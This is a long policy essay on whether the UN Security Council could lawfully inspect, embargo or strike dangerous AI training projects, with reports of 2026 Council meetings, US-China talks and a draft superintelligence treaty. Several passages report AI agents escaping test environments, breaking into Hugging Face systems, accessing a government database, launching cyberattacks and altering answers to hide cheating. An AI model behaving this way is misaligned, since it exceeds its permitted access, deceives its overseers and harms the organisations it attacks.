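The International Court of Justice came close to reviewing a Security Council resolution in the Lockerbie case. Libya sued Britain and the United States in March 1992 under a treaty on attacks against aircraft, which let it try the two suspects itself. Three days after the hearings on Libya's request for urgent protection, the Council adopted Resolution 748, which obliged Libya to meet the demands for their surrender. The Court refused the request by eleven votes to five, because under Article 103 the resolution appeared to override the treaty. In 1998 it decided it could still hear the main case, because Libya had filed it before the Council adopted the resolution. The parties dropped the case in 2003, before the Court had ruled on whether the resolution was valid.

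Many lawyers think that the Council cannot override peremptory norms, such as the bans on genocide and torture. In 1993 Elihu Lauterpacht, a judge in Bosnia's case against Yugoslavia, suggested, writing only for himself, that the Council's arms embargo might lose its force if it was helping genocide to succeed. In the Kadi case, a lower European Union court said in 2005 that it could test the Council's resolutions only against peremptory norms, and it found no breach. The higher court ruled for Kadi in 2008, but its ruling applied only to the EU's own regulation and did not affect the Council's resolution.

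None of these courts can routinely strike down a resolution. In 1962 the International Court of Justice noted that the Charter's drafters had not accepted proposals to give it the final say on what the Charter means, and in 1971 it said that it "does not possess powers of judicial review or appeal" over the Council's decisions. Only states can be parties to its cases, so nobody can sue the Council there. The General Assembly can ask for an advisory opinion, but this would not bind the Council. The Yugoslavia tribunal could examine the legality of its own creation because a defendant had challenged it. European judges can free a person from European law, but states remain bound by the Charter.

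Judicial review of the Council's measures could take too long. The Lockerbie case lasted eleven years, and a target could use a much shorter delay to finish its project. But without judicial review, the Council decides how far its own power extends. A review soon after a measure takes effect would avoid most of the delay, though the permanent members have shown little interest in creating one.

Measures against AI would seldom breach the limits that courts have proposed on the Council's power. No peremptory norm protects a training run or a right to buy chips. If the Council ordered states to freeze the assets of named engineers, those engineers might win at the EU Court of Justice, as Kadi did, and European governments would then have to choose between obeying their own courts and meeting their obligations under the Charter. The most relevant limit is that the Council must use its power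 for peace. A resolution meant to protect American and Chinese companies from a competitor would exceed that purpose, but its sponsors would cite only safety, and no court would be able to question their motives.

### What the Council would have to find

The most recent research on the Council and AI contains little on whether the Council could lawfully act against an AI project. The Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, a September 2026 study from New York University, lists five gaps in the Council's ability to deal with AI. One is that AI's implications for findings under Article 39 "remain underdeveloped". Others are the Council's lack of regular access to technical experts and its difficulty in deciding who is responsible for harm. The Center is mainly concerned with AI as a tool of war, for instance in targeting or disinformation.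 The Council can usually add such uses to a conflict already on its agenda, but a dangerous project in a peaceful country would need its own Article 39 finding.

If the Council found that a training run threatened the peace, its finding would be a prediction. The nuclear cases are the nearest precedents, because the Council acted on what the programmes might produce. But nobody knows how much computing power produces an AI that people cannot control, whereas physicists know roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needs. The Council would therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the size of the run, the behaviour of the developer's earlier models and the quality of its containment. A refusal to admit inspectors would count too, though less than it would against a country that had promised to admit them.

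Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) gives a reason to act early. The dangers of a new technology may become fully visible only after people have deployed it widely, when they are harder to contain. This is a good argument for paying attention, and the organization uses it to recommend an informal expert group. It gives much less support for finding that a particular training run is a threat. However, the law would not require the Council to prove that, because the Charter sets no standard of proof.

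Article 40 offers a more cautious course. Before deciding on sanctions or force, the Council may call on the parties to accept provisional measures that do not prejudice their rights. It could ask the host to pause the run for sixty days while experts examine it, and ask the other governments to stop threatening a strike. The appeal judges in the Tadić case called such measures a "holding operation". Lawyers disagree about whether the Council must first make a finding under Article 39, and the host need not comply unless the Council makes the request binding.

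**An escaped agent.** An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on computers by itself. The easiest case for lawful Council action would be an agent that had escaped and was doing serious damage. Something like it has happened on a small scale. In July 2026 agents built by the American company OpenAI got out of their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face traced about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

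These intrusions probably did too little harm for a credible finding, but a similar attack on hospitals or power grids in several countries would be enough. The Council would then have records of what had happened, which are much firmer evidence than a forecast. According to Security Council Report, cyberattacks are hard to trace because the evidence is scattered across countries, and linking an attack to a device may not reveal who ordered it. The Center on International Cooperation similarly thinks the Council was designed on the assumption that actors can be identified. This matters less for the finding than it might seem, since the Council called the Ebola outbreak a threat even though nobody was responsible for it.

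The Council cannot give orders to an AI agent, but it could order all states to shut down servers running copies of the agent and to preserve the records, much as Resolution 1373 required them to freeze terrorists' money. If one government refused, the Council could treat the refusal itself as a threat to the peace, as it did with Libya's refusal in 1992.

Once a developer publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy and run it. An embargo on the developer's country would not remove those copies, so the Council would need a general rule for all states. The threat to the peace would be what private groups could do with the model.

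Resolution 1540 may already apply to some AI models. It requires states to control technology that could help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons if a multilateral agreement covers that technology or a national control list includes it. A government that put an AI model with this capability on its list would arguably have to control the model's export. The resolution would be hard to apply to an unlisted model, and once thousands of people had downloaded it, enforcing any rule would mean searching private computers.

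The Council would also need to know how much the model adds to what people could already do. A test might compare how well non-experts with and without the model can plan the production of a pathogen. Unlike nerve gas, which has few beneficial uses, the same model might also help many more people design vaccines or repair software. In that case, even a clear test result would not settle whether the model was a threat to the peace.

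### Three years of meetings

Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. At that meeting, China said that AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. Russia doubted that the Council should discuss AI. The United States convened the second meeting in December 2024 and South Korea the third in September 2025. By then, as Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains, most members agreed that misuse of AI could threaten peace but disagreed about whether the Council was the right place to deal with it.

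At the 2025 debate the Secretary-General, António Guterres, again asked for a binding ban by 2026 on weapons that kill without human control, according to the United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)*. On 31 December 2025 Slovenia, Denmark, Greece and France, the only permanent member among them, issued a joint statement promising to keep following AI's implications for the Council's work. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, notes that the four states took no position on how to govern AI.

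The Council's meeting of 23 September 2026 was its first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. France held the presidency, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs a scientific panel that the General Assembly created, spoke first. He told the Council that AI agents from leading companies had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating. According to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), he said that the Council faced "an unprecedented threat" that no country could contain alone.

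Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, largely agreed with him about the danger. "We could lose control of the future to AI," Altman said, and Amodei thought that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole (ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes both). A company that calls its own product dangerous is usually credible because it has something to lose, but some people suspect that such warnings are marketing, as Bengio acknowledged. He answered that independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour, and this is better evidence than the companies' own statements.

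Their proposals were much milder than their warnings. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes what each speaker wanted:

- Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.
- Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and secure channels for warning other governments about new vulnerabilities.
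- Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, together with ways to verify that states keep their commitments.
- Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wanted companies to share full records of what their agents do.

All of this could be done by treaty or voluntary agreement, without Chapter VII. Delangue also warned against letting frightening stories guide decisions, and thought the greatest danger was an unequal distribution of powerful AI among companies and countries. Bengio rejected the idea that the companies are trapped in a race, saying they could choose to slow down. If that is true, their home governments could make them slow down, and the Council would be needed mainly if those governments refused.

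The Council returned to the subject on 24 November, in an open debate on resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change. Guterres said the Council had a "special duty" to keep competition over new technologies from destabilizing peace, and called for a framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He was still urging states to begin negotiating the weapons ban he had wanted them to finish by 2026. In more than three years of meetings, the Council has imposed no coercive measure over AI.

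### How the five might vote

Any of the five permanent members can veto a finding under Article 39, though not the holding of meetings like these. Their stated positions therefore matter a good deal, even though none of them was discussing a particular resolution.

France seems the least likely to object. It argues that AI gives more people access to knowledge they could use in cyber, biological or chemical attacks. The Center on International Cooperation points out that this would bring the technology within the Council's remit. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that Barrot also said AI's capabilities should grow no faster than people's ability to understand and control the risks, and urged states to write common rules within the UN. France could easily support a finding of a threat to the peace and still oppose force, as it did over the Strait of Hormuz.

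Britain is nearly as favourable, but has put more of its effort elsewhere. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that governments could not leave it to the companies to prevent disaster, and promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, gives Burnham's position that humans "must always retain control over AI systems". Having said this, Britain would find it embarrassing to veto action against an AI that had escaped.

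Russia's position suggests it would veto any general rule on AI. 尚 and 谭 report that its deputy ambassador said in September that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, and that international talks should be between governments and proceed by consensus. In 2025 Russia had also objected to the Council pre-empting work in other UN bodies. It vetoed the climate draft on much the same grounds. These objections would not prevent it from voting for measures against a terrorist group that used AI.

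China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, but it does not necessarily want the Council to give orders. In Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), China's ambassador, Fu Cong, says that every country has the right to choose its own AI technology, and criticizes exclusive groups that make others take sides. A chip embargo on a developing country would conflict with both points, and China might well veto it. Fu also calls for firm action against terrorists and criminal gangs that misuse AI, and for humans to keep the final decision over its military uses. China could therefore support a resolution modelled on 1540, provided it did not restrict open-source models.

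The United States has been the bluntest in opposing international control of AI. In the Council's 2025 debate, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that his government would "totally reject" centralized control and global governance of AI by international bodies, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. A year later he told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI's development or to constrain it with new global structures. The United States would almost certainly veto a resolution that required licenses for large training runs everywhere or sent inspectors to American companies.

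That objection is to rules that would also bind the United States, so it would not necessarily apply to sanctions on one foreign project. The American government has been trying to enforce Council sanctions on Iran while resisting international rules for its own AI companies. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that American officials were also discussing joint responses to certain security threats with their allies.

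Measures against private groups, or against a country whose AI project none of the five permanent members wants to protect, are therefore the most likely to avoid a veto. The Council is least likely to act against the most advanced projects, because the United States and China dominate the technology. It could lawfully have called OpenAI's escaped agents a threat to the peace if they had done enough damage, but any order to the company would have depended on American consent. The United States and China have instead made their own narrow agreement on AI incidents, which the Council has no part in enforcing.

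## Measures against AI projects: what Council approval would justify

In the hypothetical case of the AI training run, the worried governments want the host country to admit inspectors and want exporters to stop selling it chips. They also want permission to bomb the data centre as a last resort. The Council could approve these measures, a permanent member could veto them, or the United States and China could agree on them without the Council. How much it matters which of these happens depends partly on who else is carrying out similar training runs.

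### Where the leading projects are

Nearly all the leading AI developers are American or Chinese. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) reports that in September 2026 American models held the top six places on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from unnamed AI models, and that seven or eight of the top twenty were Chinese. The American lead was small, since users would prefer the best American model to the best Chinese one only about 55 per cent of the time, according to Stanford University figures that Huxiu quotes.

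Such rankings measure what users like, which is a poor guide to danger, and they leave out unreleased models. But the hardware is in much the same countries. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in their sample of large AI clusters and China about 15 per cent. The sample was incomplete and is now more than a year old, though the largest building programmes since then have also been American. Britain and France have developers too, such as the American-owned Google DeepMind in London and Mistral in Paris.

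The Council therefore cannot stop the most advanced training runs unless the United States or China consents to having its own stopped. Without that consent, it can stop only less advanced projects, and not all of those. For example, the United States would probably veto a measure against a data centre in the Gulf that ran American chips for American companies.

The veto is a bigger problem for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. The five permanent members had already built their bombs when they told Iraq, North Korea and Iran not to, and a stored bomb is fairly safe until someone decides to use it. A training run might be dangerous even if nobody means any harm, and states with vetoes are still carrying out the largest ones. Because these states could veto measures against their own training runs, most of the activity the Council was supposed to control would be exempt.

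### Whether stopping a newcomer protects everyone

Supporters of Council action can reply that an uncontrollable AI would threaten everyone, so stopping one dangerous project helps everyone, whoever orders it and whatever other projects continue. Suppose that the leaders' projects have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and the newcomer's has a 5 per cent chance, and that the two risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

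1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 0.145.

Stopping the newcomer reduces the risk to 0.10. That reduction is well worth having, even though most of the risk remains and comes from the countries ordering the newcomer to stop.

The calculation assumes the leaders carry on as before. If they slow down because they have one fewer competitor, the benefit is larger. But they might also hire the newcomer's engineers and buy the chips it can no longer get, since an embargo on one customer does not reduce the number of chips factories make. If this raised the leaders' own risk from 10 to 14.5 per cent, it would cancel the benefit.

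The reply also works better for accidents than for abuses of power. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, could put its owners beyond democratic control even if it did exactly what they told it. The paper is mainly concerned with democracy in the United States, but foreigners would have even less say. A small country might reasonably fear an American or Chinese monopoly as much as an accident, and removing a third competitor would not reassure it.

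The danger of a project is also hard to establish. If the host is two years behind the leaders, the leaders have probably done something similar already, and the accusers need to explain why it would be more dangerous this time. They may have a good reason, such as poor security or a plan to publish the model's weights. If the host is ahead of the leaders or using a new method, nobody has relevant experience. The danger may be greater, but the permanent members also have more interest in stopping a rival, and their approval is weak evidence of danger when they all want the target to fail.

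The accusers could largely overcome this suspicion by stopping their own comparable training runs. A government that says the work is too dangerous is much easier to believe when it gives up something valuable itself than when it asks only its competitor to stop.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

So far the United States and China have promised each other much less than that. They first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the American government changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for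 the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

The two governments returned to the subject after a reported mistake by an AI chatbot. According to Huxiu's account of a CNN report, an American military analyst used the chatbot in spring 2026 to study a Chinese cargo ship, and it wrongly said the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for an operation to board the ship when a senior analyst saw that the claim was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment. CNN published the story on 18 September, and two days later the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Neither government has linked the proposal to the incident or CNN's story.

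The talks left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Within a week the two governments had announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed on what BigGo Finance calls minimum guardrails for AI (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). They also agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

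Much of the alert system was still vague two days before the Shenzhen meeting. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In September, Huxiu reported that the two sides had not settled who would decide whether an incident was serious enough to report. Trump said that month that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

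A channel like this could still prevent a war. If an AI system wrongly identifies China as responsible for something, an American official can call Beijing and ask. But the host in the hypothetical case is not part of the channel, so nobody would have to check with it before acting on a false report. An agreement between two countries also cannot bind a third. The host could learn from the agreement that the two largest AI powers share a concern, and those powers would be less likely to fight each other over how to respond. But the agreement would be poor evidence that the host was dangerous, because the same two countries have the most to lose from a new competitor.

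### A draft treaty with two vetoes

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, have drafted a much more ambitious agreement between the same two countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), about a quarter of what the researchers estimate the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

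The United States and China would be the only initial members of an Executive Council. Its decisions would require consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of the technical body that monitors chips and training. Other countries could suggest amendments, but only the Executive Council could adopt them. This is an even smaller oligarchy than the Security Council's five permanent members, but an important difference is that the ban on large training runs would apply to the two members themselves.

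Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped, the next closest competitor would probably need a couple of years. They therefore included strict rules for countries that do not join:

- Under Article I, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. Parties must assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent its development in non-party states.
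- Article VI sets a "presumption of denial" for sales of chipmaking equipment to non-parties. Its commentary says that parties may buy AI chips and non-parties may not. Other advanced chips can go to non-parties only if the technical body authorizes and tracks the sale.
- Article X encourages parties to help detect dangerous AI work in non-party countries, but does not oblige them to.
- Article XII gives any party much the same right of pre-emptive sabotage or attack as the draft on the website If Anyone Builds It. A party may take these "Protective Actions" against any state, party or not, on credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement's limits, or is about to. They must be necessary and proportionate, and a last resort.
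- Under Article XV, a party that withdraws must give a year's notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters. It remains open to Protective Actions afterwards.

A definition elsewhere in the draft makes these rules harsher by providing that any unauthorized AI development exceeding the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". If the host's run used 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a party could therefore treat it as an attempt to build superintelligence, even if the resulting model was no better than ones already in public use. States that accept this presumption for themselves cannot impose it on a country that has not joined. The draft would also give an accused party five days to explain itself, but it gives an accused outsider no hearing.

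A Protective Action would not require a prior vote. In principle this removes the permanent members' immunity, because any party could act against the United States or China too, though in practice few would dare. The Executive Council would review each action afterwards, but its consensus rule would presumably let the United States or China block a finding against itself if it were the attacker. Either country could also block a special inspection of its own sites, although the draft lets them monitor each other in other ways.

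Scher and colleagues say they wrote the permission down because clear threats deter better and a written rule can limit abuse. They set sensible limits. An attacker must publish its reasons, may not annex territory or occupy it permanently, and must stop once the danger is over. But the attacker would decide for itself whether the evidence was good enough to justify an attack. Of the precedents they cite, the Council authorized only the sanctions on Iran, not the Stuxnet cyberattack or the air strikes of June 2025.

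The Security Council could make the draft's limits legally binding everywhere by adopting them under Chapter VII, much as it did in 2001 with rules from a treaty that few states had ratified. Russia, Britain and France could each veto the resolution, and each might ask why it had no seat on the Executive Council.

### Whether heavy enforcement is necessary

Katzke and Futerman doubt that a ban on superintelligence would need military enforcement. People who want the United States to race to build it assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that, under these assumptions, a country that races risks attack from rivals who fear defeat and might lose control of what it builds, so every country would prefer that nobody raced.

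Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but in a trust dilemma each side wants to cheat only if it expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman illustrate it with invented payoffs. If both states hold back, each gets 10, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table has these last two figures the other way round, which does not fit the game they describe.) Let *p* be the chance that the other state will hold back. Holding back is then the better choice if

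10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which means *p* > 1/9.

A state would need only about 11 per cent confidence in its rival, so even quite unreliable inspections would suffice. Katzke and Futerman conclude that enforcement would probably be unnecessary, because fear of the conflict a race would cause might be enough.

The result depends heavily on the payoffs, however. If being left behind is worth −50 instead of 0, a state needs to be 86 per cent confident. A payoff of −50 is not unreasonable, since Katzke and Futerman themselves assume that states fear being at a rival's mercy above almost everything else. They could answer that racing may end just as badly, which would lower the threshold again.

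Their argument is a good reason to think that the United States and China could restrain each other without bombing anyone. It is less helpful with the hypothetical host, because it assumes a well-informed state and the host does not believe the danger is real. But it is a reason to try persuading the host before threatening it. A government that came to share the fear would have its own reason to stop, and no embargo or strike would be needed.

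### The three measures judged

| Measure | Council approves | Permanent member vetoes | Only the US and China agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection demand | Binding, and justified on modest evidence | A request that states can back with offers | A request from the host's main competitors |
| Chip embargo | Binding on all UN members, and justified if narrow and temporary | Voluntary, but lawful for many exporters | Probably effective, but suspect if their own projects continue |
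| Strike | Lawful, but justified only on very strong evidence | Unlawful and almost certainly wrong | Unlawful, with less risk of a great-power war |

Council approval matters most for inspections. It turns a request into a legal duty, and fairness gives the host state a reason to comply, because it joined the UN and would expect other states to comply in its place. The evidence for an inspection need not be very strong, because a careful inspection does little harm to an innocent country and may clear it of suspicion. Neither Council approval nor a refusal to admit inspectors would prove that the training run is dangerous.

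The host might refuse because it fears spying. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. An AI company would also worry about its methods, which competitors would pay a great deal to see. The MIRI draft partly addresses these concerns by requiring inspectors to examine code and data at the site and forbidding them to take any away. The Council should also choose inspectors who do not work for the host's rivals.

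If a permanent member vetoes the demand, the host breaks no law by refusing, but it may still be acting wrongly. A government that exposes other people to a serious risk ought to let them check how serious it is, even without Council approval. Other states can offer chips or money in return for access. They would have more to offer if the United States and China reached an agreement, but the host could reasonably insist on neutral inspectors.

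A chip embargo would do little about the present training run, because the chips the host already owns would keep working. It would be better suited to preventing the next one. Its drafters would also have to decide whether to let the host's companies rent chips in other countries over the internet, which would allow them to continue training there.

The Council's approval would oblige every UN member to join in and would protect exporters from claims under their trade agreements. This could matter less than it sounds, because so few companies make the best chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them, and two or three firms dominate the production of specialized memory. A resolution would bind the Netherlands but not Taiwan,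 which is not a UN member. Taiwan did, however, ban trade with North Korea in 2017 in line with Council resolutions.

A few governments could therefore impose most of the embargo after a veto by restricting their own exports. How well it worked would depend on who cast the veto. China makes its own AI chips and could sell them to the host if it opposed the embargo, whereas a British veto would give the host hardly any new suppliers.

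An embargo agreed on by the United States and China would close that gap, and might work about as well as one from the Council. But it would look like two dominant companies agreeing to cut off supplies to a third, which a competition court would view with suspicion even if the companies said it was for safety. The two governments could justify the embargo if they accepted the same limits on training at home. Otherwise, they would need convincing evidence from someone else that the targeted project was unusually dangerous.

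In all three situations, the embargo should exempt hospitals and other harmless users as far as exporters can identify them. The Council's approval shows that enough of its members were willing to impose the embargo, but not that the harm to these users is proportionate.

People who favour a strike on a data centre are likely to point to the stakes. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable, and the deaths at one data centre seem few compared with the loss of everyone. But this argument applies at least as strongly to the largest American and Chinese data centres, and any frightened government could use it. Governments would spare those sites for fear of retaliation, which is a sound reason not to bomb a great power but does not show that the host state's technicians have done anything to lose their right not to be killed.

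A strike therefore needs strong evidence about this particular run. The Council should have good reason to believe that the run is likely to produce an AI beyond anyone's control, that this will happen soon, and that nothing less deadly would prevent it. It should also have reason to think bombing will work, which it may not if the developers keep copies of the model elsewhere. Approval makes the strike lawful, exposes the case to governments that do not stand to gain, and makes a wider war less likely, but it does not show that these conditions are met. In the earlier example where all five permanent members wanted the target to fail, an approved accusation was more likely to be false than true.

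After a veto, the attackers would have to meet an even higher standard, because they would also be breaking the law. They would need to have persuaded at least nine Council members, and the attack would have to be the last chance to prevent a catastrophe. It is hard to describe a realistic training run that meets both conditions, because experts disagree so much about what any run will produce.

An agreement between the United States and China to strike a data centre in another country would remove the serious danger of the two fighting each other over it, but would barely strengthen the case against the host country. If both wanted a resolution authorizing the strike, only Britain, France and Russia could veto it, so two governments with good evidence would have every reason to ask for one. If they bombed the data centre without asking, other states could fairly conclude that they did not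 expect to convince anyone.

### Conditions for a stronger mandate

The Council could make its approval more trustworthy, although permanent members could block several of the best ways of doing so.

| Condition | What it would add | Whether a permanent member could veto it |
|---|---|---|
| The same rules for the five | Shows that they believe their own warnings | Yes, and could veto later enforcement too |
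| Independent technical findings | Evidence that does not come from the accusers | Only if the Council has to create the body |
| A hearing for the target | A chance to correct mistakes | Not an invitation to speak, but yes for a binding right of review |
| An expiry date | Makes supporters justify continuing | Yes, by vetoing a draft that includes one |
| General Assembly endorsement | Support from states that could be the next target | No |

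Rules that also bound the five permanent members would best answer the suspicion that they are protecting their own companies. The Council could adopt such rules under Chapter VII, but any permanent member could then veto penalties for breaking them. An automatic penalty might avoid that veto. For example, the resolution could say that chip deliveries to any country stop when inspectors report a serious violation there, and resume only when the Council votes to allow it. An offending permanent member could not use its veto to restore its own supplies, and another could veto their resumption. The five would have to accept this in advance, as Russia and China did with the snapback on Iran, but the United States has recently rejected much weaker international rules.

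Independent findings are a more promising place to start. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency separates inspection from punishment. The agency can inspect a state and report it to the Council, but cannot take action itself. Thirteen of the thirty-five seats on its board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's members elect the other twenty-two. No board member has a veto, so the board could report Iran in September 2026 although China and Russia voted against doing so. An AI agency on this model would give the United States and China permanent influence without letting either suppress a finding. The technical body in the MIRI draft would be much less independent, because either country could veto its decisions.

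States would have to create such an agency by treaty, and it could not inspect countries that refused to join. Wasil and colleagues also cite the treaty on biological weapons, which has no inspectors, as a warning. The Soviet Union secretly broke it until defectors revealed the programme, yet the United States later rejected a proposed verification method because it might expose companies' confidential information. American AI companies would probably make the same objection. Until there is an agency, the scientific panel that the General Assembly created can assess published evidence, but it has no power to enter a data centre.

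A hearing is easier to arrange. Article 32 of the Charter already requires the Council to invite a state that is party to a dispute under consideration to take part, without a vote, in the discussion. The invitation is procedural, so no permanent member can veto it. But a speech in the Council chamber does little for a government that has not seen the evidence against it. The host should be able to examine the main claims and answer them before independent experts. The false report about the Chinese ship shows why, since the ship's owners could presumably have said what it was carrying.

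An expiry date matters more for AI than for most sanctions because the technology changes quickly. According to estimates that Scher and colleagues cite, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, or a hundredfold in a little over four years. By then, a small cluster might be able to manage a training run that required a giant data centre when the Council imposed its limit, so the limit would be far too loose. An embargo on the host might also be pointless, because the host could do the same work with its remaining chips. The MIRI draft would ban much AI research to prevent this. A year is probably long enough for any such measure to run before the Council must review it.

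The General Assembly could endorse a measure without risk of a veto. Its members are interested in AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's 2026 general debate mentioned it, up from five in 2022. Most of these countries have no leading AI company to protect and could one day be targets themselves, so their support would be hard to dismiss as commercial rivalry. Article 12 of the Charter bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute while the Council is dealing with it, but in 2004 the International Court of Justice accepted the practice of both bodies considering the same matter at once.

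An inspection demand needs little more than independent inspectors and a fair hearing. An embargo should also have an expiry date, and the five permanent members should either accept similar limits or produce independent evidence that the host is a special case. A strike requires independent findings. Even a unanimous Council and a large majority in the Assembly could not replace them, because without them most of the governments voting could not know whether the training run was dangerous.
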